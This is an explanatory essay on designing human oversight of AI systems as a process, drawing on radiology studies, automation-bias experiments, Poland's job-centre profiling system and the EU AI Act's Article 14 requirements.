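# Designing human oversight of AI systems as a process

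## What human oversight is and what makes it a process

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to watch the system in use and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and public agencies rely on it as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The simplest form is a single checkpoint, where one person's approval of each output is the only human safeguard. An oversight process divides the work among several roles and sets out in advance who watches what, when they can step in, how they resolve disagreements and what they record.

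### One tool, two arrangements

An AI tool might check computed tomography (CT) scans of the head for bleeding inside the skull, marking suspicious regions and giving a probability of bleeding. If human oversight is a single checkpoint, a radiologist opens the scan, sees the tool's result, reads the images and signs the report, and nobody else looks at what the tool did.

One reader can do this very well. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) followed three commercial tools in 67 Moscow hospitals between 2022 and 2024. Radiologists could consult the tool's result or ignore it. Two experts then checked a random sample of 3,409 scans, of which 1,101 showed bleeding. The tools missed 45 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists missed 12 bleeds and raised four false alarms. The experts could see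 the radiologists' reports while they judged, which probably made the radiologists look a little better than they were, but the gap is wide.

The tools had flagged all 12 misses, but each time the radiologist signed a report without the right answer, for reasons the researchers could not establish. If signing is the last step, nobody learns that the radiologist's reading differed from the tool's.

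A process can start from the difference between the tool's reading and the radiologist's. In the Moscow sample, the tool flagged 305 scans that the radiologist called clean. Sending all of these to a second radiologist would have required 305 extra readings and covered the 12 bleeds that the first radiologist missed, or about 25 readings per missed bleed. Khoruzhaya and colleagues recommend a similar process, in which radiologists verify the tool's positive results, possibly at the end of a shift so that alerts do not interrupt them. A second radiologist can also miss bleeds, however. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), the tools flagged 24 bleeds that a first radiologist had missed, and a second radiologist found 16 of those.

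Other parts of a process work over weeks. The Moscow experts audited 80 random scans per tool each month, and such audits reveal things that a radiologist reading one scan at a time would struggle to notice. One of the three tools wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean scans, while the other two wrongly flagged fewer than a tenth. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) outlines a full process for head scans. Senior radiologists and safety staff review alert rates, incident reports and clusters of overrides (cases in which a clinician replaced the tool's result with a human decision). They do this weekly or monthly, and after an incident or a software update, and can restrict or suspend the tool. Compliance officers and regulators check the tool's use against its approval and can order its withdrawal.

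Software can do some of the checking. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to extract the diagnosis from each radiologist's written report, for comparison with the AI tool's result. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran five other models beside a commercial tool and used their agreement to mark which results needed a closer look. This method can miss errors that all the models share. In 138 of 2,919 scans, all five models agreed with the tool and all of them were wrong. Many hospitals have no such monitoring, and Fang and colleagues describe radiology AI tools as "commonly unmonitored once deployed".

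### A working definition

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

The word "deliberate" excludes luck. A nurse who happens to notice a wrong flag has helped the patient, but the hospital has oversight only if it gave someone the job, trained that person and allowed time for the work. The test of success is also demanding, because a count of approvals doesn't measure harm. Gaube and colleagues distinguish levels of ambition. At the lowest, people take over when the system fails, as when radiologists read unaided because the server is down. Above that, they detect and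 correct wrong outputs. At the highest, people and system together do better than either alone. The Moscow radiologists did far better than the tools, but the 12 ignored flags show that radiologists and tools together could have done better still.

The definition separates two layers. The task layer covers the job itself, here finding bleeding on a scan and making a diagnosis, and includes the tool, the radiologists who use it and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer covers the work of reducing the task layer's risks, and has its own people, software and rules. The layers describe roles, so one person can work in both. A radiologist is doing the task when she reads a scan to diagnose a patient, and she is overseeing when she notices that the tool is wrong and overrides it. Separating the layers makes it clear when a hospital has staffed only the task layer and is assuming that oversight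 will happen in the course of that work.

Within the oversight layer, people go round a loop of four steps. Gaube and colleagues illustrate it with radiology, and the same steps apply to one scan and to a whole department:

| Step | On one scan | Across the department |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The radiologist compares the tool's result with the images | A safety officer follows error trends on a dashboard |
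| Assess risk | She judges whether the wrong result could harm the patient | The officer weighs the clinical effect of the pattern |
| Decide | She chooses to override the tool | A committee limits the tool to certain patient groups |
| Intervene | She corrects the report | The clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected uses and informs the vendor |

Deciding not to act is also a decision. After an intervention, the overseer monitors again to see whether the change worked. The loops connect when an overseer escalates a problem, which means passing it to someone with more authority or different expertise. For example, a radiologist who sees the tool mistake the same kind of calcium deposit for blood three times in a week can correct the three reports and escalate the problem, but she cannot retrain the tool herself. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time, systemic and compliance oversight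 for this reason.

### Oversight and control

Other writers define oversight more narrowly, but in different ways. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) concentrates on real-time oversight, because at that stage a person can still act before the output takes effect. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) call most of that work "control", which they define as operational activity before or during the system's operation that aims to prevent failures. For them, oversight belongs to governance or comes after the fact, and it mostly detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid the next one.

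In their terms, the monthly audit in Moscow is oversight, and a block that stops a report from going out is control. The border is not sharp even in their own scheme, which includes "active oversight" by people who monitor a system live and trigger a control when they see trouble. Their factory example shows why. An automated line makes products and a human inspector rejects the bad ones. Management can describe this as a machine with a person overseeing it, or as a single system that includes the inspector.

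If the radiologist oversees the tool from outside, a hospital may feel that it has done its duty once she is in place. If she is part of the system, the hospital has to judge the combined error rate of tool and radiologist, and someone else has to monitor it. Two hospitals could also both truthfully report "human oversight" even if one had a radiologist at every screen but no audits, and the other had careful audits but no way to stop a wrong result today. Manheim and Homewood insist that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some control. An audit that finds a faulty tool protects the next patient only if the auditor, or somebody the auditor can reach, can switch the tool off.

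The wider definition from Gaube and colleagues suits design better because it covers both the person at the screen and the committee. Designers also need the narrower definition as a check, because they should be able to say which harm each activity called oversight can still stop.

### In the loop and on the loop

Much writing on human oversight distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, from a human "on the loop", who supervises a system that runs without them. The first label has several meanings, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to aviation, where the person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data.

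*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives a clearer test for whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. A person is in the loop if the process produces no decision without their contribution, which makes them a gate. A person is on the loop if the process runs by default and they can prevent, change or override the result, which makes them a switch. For example, a computer that acts only after a human approves has a person in the loop, and one that gives the human a limited time to veto has a person on the loop.

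They also argue that oversight proper belongs to the switch. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without real judgement, is a component of the process. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) likewise holds that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight. This is right about routine approval, but a person's position in the process is a poor guide to whether they oversee it. The Moscow radiologists were gates, because every report needed their conclusion, but they still corrected the tools' errors, presumably because they read the images themselves. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles. They worry that whoever runs a process loses critical distance from it, and they suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level.

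The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't specify how a hospital should carry out oversight. A radiologist in the loop may form her opinion before or after seeing the tool's result, with or without the patient's earlier scans, and in one minute or ten. A safety officer on the loop may watch a live display or read the log four weeks later. Baum and Laux count both as "on the loop", though only watching the live display can help the patient being scanned at the time.

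### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and automation bias

To compare oversight arrangements, a designer needs to measure how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer identifies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. Both rates measure the reviewer's performance. The tool's own misses and false flags are among the outputs the reviewer has to judge.

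Suppose the tool processes 1,000 scans, 45 of which show bleeding. It misses five bleeds and wrongly flags 95 clean scans, so 100 outputs are wrong and 900 are right. A radiologist corrects 94 of the 95 false flags and one of the five misses, but she also rejects nine correct results. Her catch rate is 95 out of 100, or 95%, and her false-alarm rate is nine out of 900, or 1%. Despite these rates, four patients with bleeding have gone home. She caught only 20% of the missed bleeds, which are the errors that matter most, so a designer should compute the catch rate separately for each kind of error. The designer also needs to consider both rates together, because a reviewer can get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything or avoid all false alarms by accepting everything.

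The radiologist in this example may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) traces the idea to aviation research and cites an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when a supposed AI suggestion was wrong. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) describes two kinds of error that the bias produces: people follow a wrong recommendation, or they fail to act because the system did not flag a problem, as with the four patients sent home. The EDPS observes that when a reviewer accepts outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

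The Moscow figures suggest a different failure, in which radiologists contradicted correct results. The tools were wrong on 338 scans, and the published cross-table implies that the radiologists' reports were right on all of them. The radiologists contradicted 16 of the tools' 3,071 correct results, or 0.5%. These were their only errors, and 12 were missed bleeds. The tools had identified those bleeds, so more suspicion of the tools would not have prevented the misses.

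A survey suggests how radiologists come to dismiss correct flags. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports what 65 radiologists who read scans remotely thought of a similar tool. Only 12 found its false alarms rare enough to be acceptable, and two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Four said they looked less carefully after a negative result, but the true number may be higher because people often don't notice their own inattention.

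### The parts of the design and their order

Once an organisation has set the goals of oversight, it designs the process by deciding on roles, information, timing, procedures for disagreement, and records. It makes these decisions in roughly that order because later ones depend on earlier ones.

Roles come first because a hospital must know who the second reader is, and who may suspend the tool, before it can decide what to show them. Information comes next. The second reader might see the tool's mark and the first report, or only the images. Timing depends on both, because a result that reaches the radiologist after she has signed her report can lead to a correction but cannot inform her reading. Some radiologists in Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey complained of this delay. Rules for disagreement depend on all three, because they state whose reading stands when two people, or a person and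 the tool, have reached different conclusions by a given time. Records come last because they have to cover everything before them. The Moscow researchers could find the 12 ignored flags only because the hospitals' shared system had stored the tool's result and the radiologist's conclusion for each scan.

In practice, designers often have to revisit earlier decisions. A hospital that wants a second reading within the hour may find that it has only one radiologist on duty at night, and then has to reconsider the roles it assigned.

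## How well a single human checkpoint works

When a radiologist checks an AI tool's results alone, her patients depend on how many of its errors she catches and how many of its correct results she wrongly changes. Researchers have measured both in experiments with doctors, students and paid online workers, and Poland tried a single checkpoint nationwide in its job centres. Some lone reviewers remove nearly all of a system's errors, as the Moscow radiologists did, while others do worse than the system would have done on its own.

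### Expert readers and wrong suggestions

The figures of 82% and 46% in the previous section come from an experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for findings on breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested category was right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

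| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Implied accuracy on the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Suggestions alone | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The last column weights the two rates by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Only the very experienced readers did better than someone who copied every suggestion, and only by about one percentage point. These readers averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

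The rate of correct ratings after a wrong suggestion is roughly a catch rate, and it is low even for the most experienced readers. Readers at every level of experience also rejected correct suggestions about one time in five. By rejecting suggestions, the inexperienced readers lost between five and six correct answers on the 28 good suggestions and gained between two and three on the 12 bad ones. Some of the rejections probably reflect honest disagreement, since BI-RADS categories leave some room for it. The test was also hard, because the suggestions were wrong about three times as often as the Moscow tools, and ten correct suggestions at the start may have taught the readers to trust the rest.

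In a newer experiment, described in *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. The results appeared in July 2026 and are given in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, or from about ten cancers to between five and six.

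The readers coped better with false marks. On healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it, though the aided round always came second, so practice may have helped. A mark at least shows the reader where to look again. When the tool misses a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts a second look, and eye-tracking showed that readers' gaze paused slightly less often and more briefly on those cases. The differences were small (0.44 pauses a second against 0.47), so much of the loss may come from how readers judged what they saw.

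Other experiments have found that AI helps radiologists. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes one from 2025, in which 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at regions that contained real lesions. This is compatible with the Nottingham result, because a tool that is usually right can raise a reader's average accuracy while making her less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* gives an example from another medical task, predicting whether a patient is heading for an emergency. More accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, their performance got worse by more than 100%, even though the explanatory data shown with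 the prediction did not support it.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average gains can mask rare but severe failures. This matters especially for oversight, because an overseer is there to catch the system's errors. If a hospital buys a tool because it makes radiologists more accurate on average, the hospital still knows little about how well they catch the tool's errors.

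### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the widest survey of the evidence. The researchers searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate comparisons. They pooled the comparisons using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

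People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So the AI usually helped the person, but on average an organisation would have got better results by using only the person or only the AI, whichever did better alone.

The average effect varied widely between tasks. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination performed 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it performed 0.19 better, but this result came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving or rejecting an AI system's output is a decision task, so the result for decision tasks applies to a single checkpoint.

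It mattered even more who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI alone beat people, adding them cost 0.54 compared with leaving the AI to itself. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
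| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesise that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see that the species the AI suggests has the wrong beak, but people who cannot recognise a fake review can't tell which of the AI's verdicts to reject, and will reject correct ones as well as wrong ones.

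Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their results cover only the tasks and measures that researchers chose to study, and the experiments varied so much that an average is a poor guide to any one workplace. The AI systems tested are also old now. Since then, AI has overtaken people at many more tasks, which puts those tasks in the group where adding a person lowered accuracy.

### Why a better tool can make review worse

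Some arithmetic shows how this can happen even if the reviewer does not change at all. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her false-alarm rate. If she puts right every error she catches, and turns a correct output into a wrong one with every false alarm, the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review lowers the error rate only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct outputs she wrongly rejects. Suppose she catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs. If the tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, she corrects 60 and adds 45, which leaves 85. If the next version makes only 20 errors, she corrects 12 and adds 49, which leaves 57, nearly three times as many as without review. For review to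 reduce errors in that version, she would have to wrongly reject less than about 1.2% of correct outputs.

The Moscow radiologists easily passed this test because they corrected far more results than they spoiled. But the sum treats all errors as equally serious, and often they aren't. Twelve corrections can outweigh 49 new mistakes if each correction prevents a death and each mistake leads to a second scan.

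When an AI system is more accurate than its user, the two together often do worse than the system alone. Researchers have seen this in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and matching faces to photographs. Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues examined highly reliable aids in a 2025 paper, and In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* discusses possible reasons for the finding. The article suggests that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and that merely confirming the machine's answer feels wrong to them. People also underestimate a system's accuracy even when they have seen the statistics, and they accept advice more readily if they think it comes from a human.

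*Leaving money on the table* (2025) found a similar pattern in 2023 data from 127 participants, who did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. Participants consistently did worse than they would have with the best possible use of the aid, and they used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful.

These participants turned down good suggestions, an error that can occur alongside automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram readers accepted wrong suggestions and turned down good ones in the same session. A person who can't tell good outputs from bad will make both mistakes however much she trusts the system. Telling her to be more sceptical would probably raise both her catch rate and her false-alarm rate.

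### Attention over a long watch

The arithmetic above assumed a constant catch rate, but people who watch for rare events tend to get worse at spotting them over time. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and had to report occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour.

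In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, notes that readers miss what they are looking for more often as it becomes rarer. He estimates that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have disease. Even if software removed half of the women from the readers' list, the share among the rest would rise only to about 0.8%.

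The errors of a good AI tool are rare targets too. If the same effect holds for them, each improvement to the tool also makes reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. In that case, the laboratory results may overstate how well human reviewers perform in practice. Dratsch and colleagues' readers met a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases, whereas someone whose tool errs once in 200 outputs might go a whole morning without seeing a mistake. RSNA reports that those readers also sped up as the session went on, whatever their level of experience. Tiredness, practice or growing trust in the suggestions could explain this.

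### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort every unemployed person into one of three groups, called profiles. The computer recommended a profile, and an adviser accepted or changed it. The system used fixed rules, not machine learning, but many laws now give the adviser's role to people who work with AI.

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the questionnaire was scored. The software took eight of the 24 answers from the person's registration, and the adviser entered the other 16 during an interview by choosing from set lists. Each answer was worth zero to eight points. For example, a person who had registered mainly to get health insurance received four points. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, and a total above 59 put them in the third. People in the third profile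 no longer had to look for work, but they lost access to almost all training, job subsidies and similar help. That may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

Advisers hardly ever overrode the computer's results. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which they overrode just under 1% of them, and *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts corrections below 4%.

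A low override rate is reasonable when a tool is rarely wrong. In Poland, there were good reasons to expect more disagreement. The law called for help suited to each person's needs, but the ministry had tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. It did not analyse statistically whether the profiles matched people's needs. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

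Automation bias explains little of this, since many of the staff were critical of the system. They mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, according to AlgorithmWatch, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The software added to the pressure by requiring a justification only from advisers who departed from its result. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, criticises earlier research for focusing on people's cognitive limits. It groups the influences on advisers under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

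*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Advisers sometimes chose the answers they entered to influence the resulting profile, so the official figures understate how often people stepped in. For oversight, a hidden correction is almost as bad as none. It may help one job seeker, but the ministry sees a result that the adviser apparently accepted and learns nothing about what is wrong with the formula.

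Advisers had no control over the most important choices. The ministry in Warsaw later changed the target proportions to 15, 70 and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people. That one decision therefore affected more people than all the advisers' open corrections. The pressure that ended the system also came from outside the job centres. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court and won access to the scoring rules. The state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the rules on personal data breached the constitution. The government then scrapped the system.

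### Green's critique and the reply to it

Poland's system had a human in the loop throughout, which formally made it a recommendation tool. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules work this way in general. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and manuals he examined from around the world, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. An agency can therefore avoid the restriction by involving a person.

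Green argues that these rules rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. Most research suggests that they cannot do so reliably. Requiring human oversight then does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for its errors onto front-line staff. He proposes that an agency should first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and wait for public review and approval before using the algorithm. He does not want to abolish human oversight or ban algorithms from government.

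Defenders of oversight reply that it fails when it is badly designed. The EDPS accepts much of the evidence, including the mammogram experiment, but concludes that organisations must structure oversight carefully around the limits of both the system and its operators. One of its examples is the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020 to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, and warns that without such assessment, oversight could make matters worse for the people affected.

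The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific decision, which is a single checkpoint. His "institutional oversight" would be part of an oversight process in the wider sense. The two sides still disagree about whether the person at the checkpoint can do the job if the organisation sets up the checkpoint properly.

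On that question, the mammogram experiments support Green. The Nottingham readers were experienced specialists using a commercial product, and they still missed most of the cancers that the product missed. Vaccaro and colleagues' result for tasks where the AI is stronger also supports Green, as does their finding that explanations and confidence scores, two obvious ways to help a reviewer, made no significant difference on average. The bird experiment and the Moscow hospitals support the reply, because lone reviewers in both corrected a great many errors. The Polish case partly supports both sides, because management could have given advisers more time and stopped punishing disagreement, but no adviser could have fixed the formula.

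People may also contribute something that a more accurate algorithm would not. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, points out that an algorithm could predict perfectly who will stay unemployed and still assign people to programmes badly, because those at the highest risk do not necessarily benefit most. This leaves a role for caseworkers who can judge what would help.

Green's argument is the stronger one for checkpoints as organisations usually run them. The reply may be right about what good design could achieve, but there is little direct evidence for it so far. Of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis, only three gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their pooled gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain. It seems fair to ask anyone who relies on a checkpoint to show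 that it works.

### When one checkpoint is enough

One reviewer can be enough if she has few cases and ample time, the errors are visible to someone with her knowledge, and she has the competence to judge the output and the authority to reject it. With few cases, she doesn't have to stay attentive for hours. When errors are visible, she can see what is wrong with a suggestion, as the bird experts could. The Polish advisers had formal authority, but it was of little use without time and the confidence that their managers would back them.

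Suppose a town council uses a language model to turn its decisions into public notices, six a week. An officer who attended the meeting spends 15 minutes comparing each notice with the minutes, and she can rewrite or withdraw it. If one notice in ten contains an error, about 31 of the year's 312 notices are wrong. If she catches 90% of these, about three reach the public, and the council can correct them the next day. A second reader would take another 78 hours a year and catch three wrong notices at most, so the council can reasonably use only one reader.

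The same officer would be a poor safeguard if she had to clear 200 benefit decisions a day. She would have less than two and a half minutes for each, and often no document that shows the right answer. Even with unlimited time, she would miss harm that appears only across many cases. The Polish questionnaire gave every woman one point more than a man with the same answers, but an adviser who interviewed one woman at a time would have seen nothing odd about any single score.

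## Setting the goals of oversight: risks, legal duties and feasibility

Before an organisation appoints any overseers, it should work out what harm the system could cause, how much of that harm is acceptable, what the law requires, and whether people can do what the plan expects of them. A council that publishes six notices a week can easily work out what might go wrong and who would notice, but doing this for a larger system takes some effort.

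### From a list of harms to a measurable goal

Suppose a city uses an AI system to recommend which families should get emergency aid. The office receives 12,000 applications a year, and a caseworker makes each final decision. The planners could start with a table like this:

| Harm | Who could notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| A family in need gets no aid | The caseworker, or the family itself | Override the recommendation, or appeal |
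| Families with irregular incomes get too little | An analyst who compares results across thousands of cases | Have the office stop using the system for these families |
| An outdated income register distorts the recommendations | A technician who monitors incoming data | Switch to manual decisions until the data are correct |
| Reviews take so long that aid comes too late | The office manager | Move staff, or shorten the review of simple cases |
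| Families give up because the online form rejects their documents | Nobody in the office | Nothing |

A wrong refusal calls for real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm. Low payments to a whole group call for systemic oversight, in which someone watches results across many cases. Oversight itself can cause late payments. The harm in the last row has no overseer, because caseworkers never see applications that families didn't finish. The city could ask someone to phone a sample of these families each month, or fix the form.

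The middle column has to describe the job as people will actually do it. For example, a caseworker can notice a wrong refusal only if she has the family's payslips and rent contract and enough time to read them.

The planners can now set a goal. Suppose the system recommends refusing 3,000 applications a year, and a trial suggests that 240 of those refusals are wrong. The city decides that its office should wrongly refuse no more than 60 families a year. The caseworkers must therefore catch at least 180 of the 240 errors, or 75%. If the goal were only that "a human reviews every refusal", the office could meet it and still send out all 240 wrong refusals.

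A number also lets the city compare its plan with what reviewers have achieved elsewhere. The British mammogram readers in the previous section found 39% of the cancers that their AI tool had missed. Reading payslips is a different job, but the city clearly can't take 75% for granted.

The caseworkers could reach the goal by approving everybody, so the city also needs a limit on aid paid to families who do not qualify. It also needs to check the results, which it could do by having a second caseworker decide a random sample of refused applications again without seeing the first decision. If she found no mistakes in a sample of 150, the city could be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of its refusals were wrong, which is just under 60 a year.

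Choosing 60 instead of 20 or 100 means weighing families' hardship against staff time. Elected councillors or senior managers should make that choice, because a project team has no particular right to make it.

### What Article 14 requires of the design

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal rules on human oversight. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 deals with the design of high-risk systems, so it applies mainly to the provider.

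As adopted in 2024, the article requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. For the aid system, foreseeable misuse might include a busy office treating every recommendation as final.

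The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a button that lets the caseworker change the recommended amount, and tell the deployer to require her to phone the family before refusing aid.

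Article 14 also requires that overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system in a safe state (a condition in which it can do little further harm). For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article also requires a check by two people.

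The article sets no catch rate or maximum number of errors. A provider could give overseers every listed ability and they could still miss most mistakes, though it would then be hard to call the oversight effective. The wording on automation bias is especially modest because it concerns awareness, and people can be aware of a problem and do little about it, like the critical but compliant staff of the Polish job centres. Organisations have to set figures like the city's 60 wrongful refusals themselves.

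Article 14 requires that overseers be able to step in. Outside the remote biometric rule, it does not require a person to approve every output, so designers can choose when overseers check the system.

### How the Spanish supervisor puts Article 14 into practice

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has written a non-binding guide that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. The guide came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. Its two invented examples are a system that grants aid to families and a smart insulin pump.

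| What overseers must be able to do | AESIA's main measures |
|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | An interface that suits each group of users, and training followed by an assessment |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training, and tests with deliberate errors |
| Interpret the output | Plain language, and explanations of what would have changed the result |
| Override the output or not use the system | A decision in advance about how much depends on a person |
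| Stop the system | A way to switch it off immediately, and a plan for restoring the service |

AESIA places these measures within what it calls a governance model, which involves managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. The provider supplies guidance on running it, and the deployer adapts that guidance to its own organisation. For the insulin pump, the governance model would include procedures for handling alerts and checking doses, with particular attention whenever the provider releases a new version.

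The tests with deliberate errors are the most concrete proposal. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The deployer uses this mode before the system goes live and again in training, then analyses how people responded.

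AESIA wants this mode used only in test environments, because a false dose in a live system could reach a patient. That is sensible for insulin, but errors are easier to spot in a training session, where doctors probably expect them and may see one every few minutes instead of once a month. A doctor who passes the test may therefore still miss errors at work, although one who fails clearly needs help.

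AESIA also asks deployers to decide how much autonomy the system gets. It recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions to validate. It advises against reviewing decisions only afterwards, because harm to a person's rights can be hard to undo. In the aid example, an official would therefore check each proposed amount against the family's economic and social information.

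This recommendation goes further than the text of Article 14, and it has little support from the Polish job centres or the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. AESIA is right that some decisions need a check before they take effect, because a review a month later can't help someone who has already injected the wrong dose.

The insulin example works because a doctor validates or adjusts each dose before the patient fills the pump. If the pump recalculated the dose every five minutes, it would propose 288 doses a day for each patient. Doctors could still set dose limits, respond to alarms and review the results weekly, but they could not meaningfully approve each dose.

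### The deployer's duties and the new start dates

Even a well-designed system needs people to watch it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A city would fall short if it added "AI oversight" to its caseworkers' job description but gave them no training or no power to change the result. "Support" presumably includes enough time and the backing of managers, which the Polish advisers lacked.

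According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the same article also requires deployers to follow the system's instructions for use, carry out the oversight measures, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions appear. They must also ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. So if the city's income register is out of date, the city cannot simply leave the problem to the provider.

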